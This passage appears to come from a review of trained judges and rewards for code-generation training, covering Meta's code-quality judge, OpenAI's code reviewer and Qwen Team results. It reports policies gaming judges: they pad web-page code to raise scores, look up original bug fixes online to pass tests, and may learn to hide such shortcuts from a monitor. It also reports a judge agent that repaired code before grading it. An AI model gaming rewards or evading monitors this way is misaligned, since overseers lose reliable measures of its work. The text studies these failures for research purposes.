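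The cause of the broken code is unknown. Fetanat doesn't attribute it to GRPO or reward hacking. The checkpoint trained with tests was damaged almost as badly, and both checkpoints had written valid code in the first run, which both count against the idea that the policy learned to fool its judge. Corrupted files or a change in how the software loaded the models could be responsible, but nobody had kept the records needed to check. The two checkpoints came from the same pipeline, so this may well be a single incident.

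Fetanat also didn't have the judge score the first run's answers again, so a change in the judge's behaviour could account for some of the difference between the runs. For the judge-trained checkpoint, the 95% confidence interval for the fall in Pass@32 is 0.07 to 5.38 points.

### Trained judges in code review

*A Note on Code Quality Score* (Wong, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Meta that uses a trained judge to help review developers' code. One copy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reads a proposed change and lists possible quality problems. A second copy, trained as a judge, scores each problem from 0 to 10. Developers see only the problems that score high enough and pass hand-written filters, which differ by type of problem and programming language.

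The judge learned from developers' written criticism of earlier automated reviews. On 200 reviews, half of which developers had marked as good and half as bad, it was right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for the untrained model and the 50% expected from guessing.

Wong and colleagues also used scores from this rather inaccurate judge to make 8,400 preference pairs, then trained the model that lists the problems on those pairs with DPO. Precision, the share of the model's findings that matched a reference list, rose from 11.1% to 13.5%. Recall, the share of the reference list that the model found, rose from 7.6% to 9.3%. The reported figures imply a reference list of about 190 problems, so the gain in recall is roughly three more matches.

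Adding the judge and the filters raised precision from 13.48% to 78.20% but lowered recall from 9.25% to 1.20%, so the complete system found only two or three of the listed problems. Wong and colleagues attribute the high precision to the trained judge, because a version with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both roles and similar filters reached only 51.63%. But that version found almost ten times as many problems, and a stricter cut-off might have raised its precision too. They don't report results for the judge without the filters.

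The reference list is another source of uncertainty. Three other language models proposed the problems on it, and engineers only confirmed or rejected them. If Meta's system found a real problem that those models had missed, the evaluation counted it as a false alarm.

Wong and colleagues have made the system available to more than 5,000 engineers, and about 60% of the votes on its comments are positive. The votes suggest that many comments are useful, but they provide no information about problems the system misses.

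OpenAI's code reviewer also gives up some recall for precision, because developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*). The reviewer can search the whole repository and run code, which helped an earlier model catch more serious problems and raise fewer false alarms. Inside OpenAI, developers change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and to 46% of those on changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent. The lower figure could mean that the reviewer is less reliable on the agent's code, but developers may also respond differently to comments on code they didn't write.

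Trębacz and colleagues argue that the reviewer that developers use shouldn't also supply the training reward. A training reward should catch as many errors as possible, even if it raises more false alarms. Meta's system shows why high precision isn't enough. A reward that penalised only one problem in eighty would give most programs the same score, leaving GRPO little to learn from. But Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a policy could learn to write overly cautious or stylised code to avoid false alarms.

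### Judges that stop working as the policy improves

A policy can also learn to exploit a judge that worked well at first. The Qwen Team (2026) reports this in *The Verification Horizon*, from training Alibaba's Qwen models to build web pages. When the judge saw only source code and fixed screenshots, the policy learned to write longer and longer styling and script code to raise its score. Zhu and colleagues had suspected that CodeScaler had a similar preference for longer programs.

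The team replaced this judge with one that tests how a page behaves. A model plans clicks, scrolls and other actions, a program carries them out in a real browser, and the judge scores a recording of the session together with the source code. Policies trained with the new judge scored higher on test tasks, and their code length stayed stable.

Comparing the earlier kind of judge with human opinion could have made it seem more reliable than it was. Two versions ranked eight models much as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.91. But they agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of 15,698 individual comparisons, and the version with the better ranking agreed less often. Ranking models averages over hundreds of tasks, which cancels many of a judge's errors, but GRPO compares answers to one task at a time.

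Using tests as the reward also had weaknesses. A policy trained this way to repair bugs in repositories learned to look up the original fix online, among other shortcuts. On three benchmarks, 28.57% of its attempts passed the tests while using a shortcut. The Qwen Team added a monitor that reads the record of each attempt and penalises such behaviour. This cut the figure to 0.56% and raised the share of problems solved without a detected shortcut from 40.22% to 60.53%. However, the team used the same monitor to detect shortcuts in the evaluation, so it would miss any that the policy had learned to hide from the monitor. The team tries to prevent this by regularly reviewing new attempts and updating the monitor to detect any new shortcuts.

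The team used an agent to judge whole software projects and found that letting it run code wasn't enough. The agent often just read the code, or tested single functions and missed that the whole project didn't work. Sometimes it repaired the code before grading it, or excused failed tests. As the team refined the instructions to fix these problems, the share of tasks on which the agent picked the best of up to four projects rose from 57.9% to 67.4%. An even longer list of rules lowered it to 59.6%. Better instructions helped here but not in Wahi's first five rounds, perhaps because the team's instructions mostly changed how the judge gathered evidence, while most of Wahi's changed how it should weigh what it saw.

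The agent was useful for choosing training data, but only when the amount of data was fixed. A model trained on 9,139 projects that the agent had rated highly scored 23.5 on a benchmark, compared with 21.6 for a model trained on the same number of projects chosen at random. A model trained on all 19,050 available projects scored 24.8.

Qwen 3.7 Plus picked the best project on 67.3% of tasks and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 54.5%, but Qwen was no better at filtering. The projects that each judge rated at least 8 out of 10 had nearly the same average test score, 0.595 for Qwen and 0.611 for DeepSeek.

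The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a policy improves, so developers must keep updating the judge. The growing web pages and the new shortcuts fit this view, but the team didn't test it directly. It compared the run with a regularly updated monitor to a run with no monitor, not to one with a fixed monitor.
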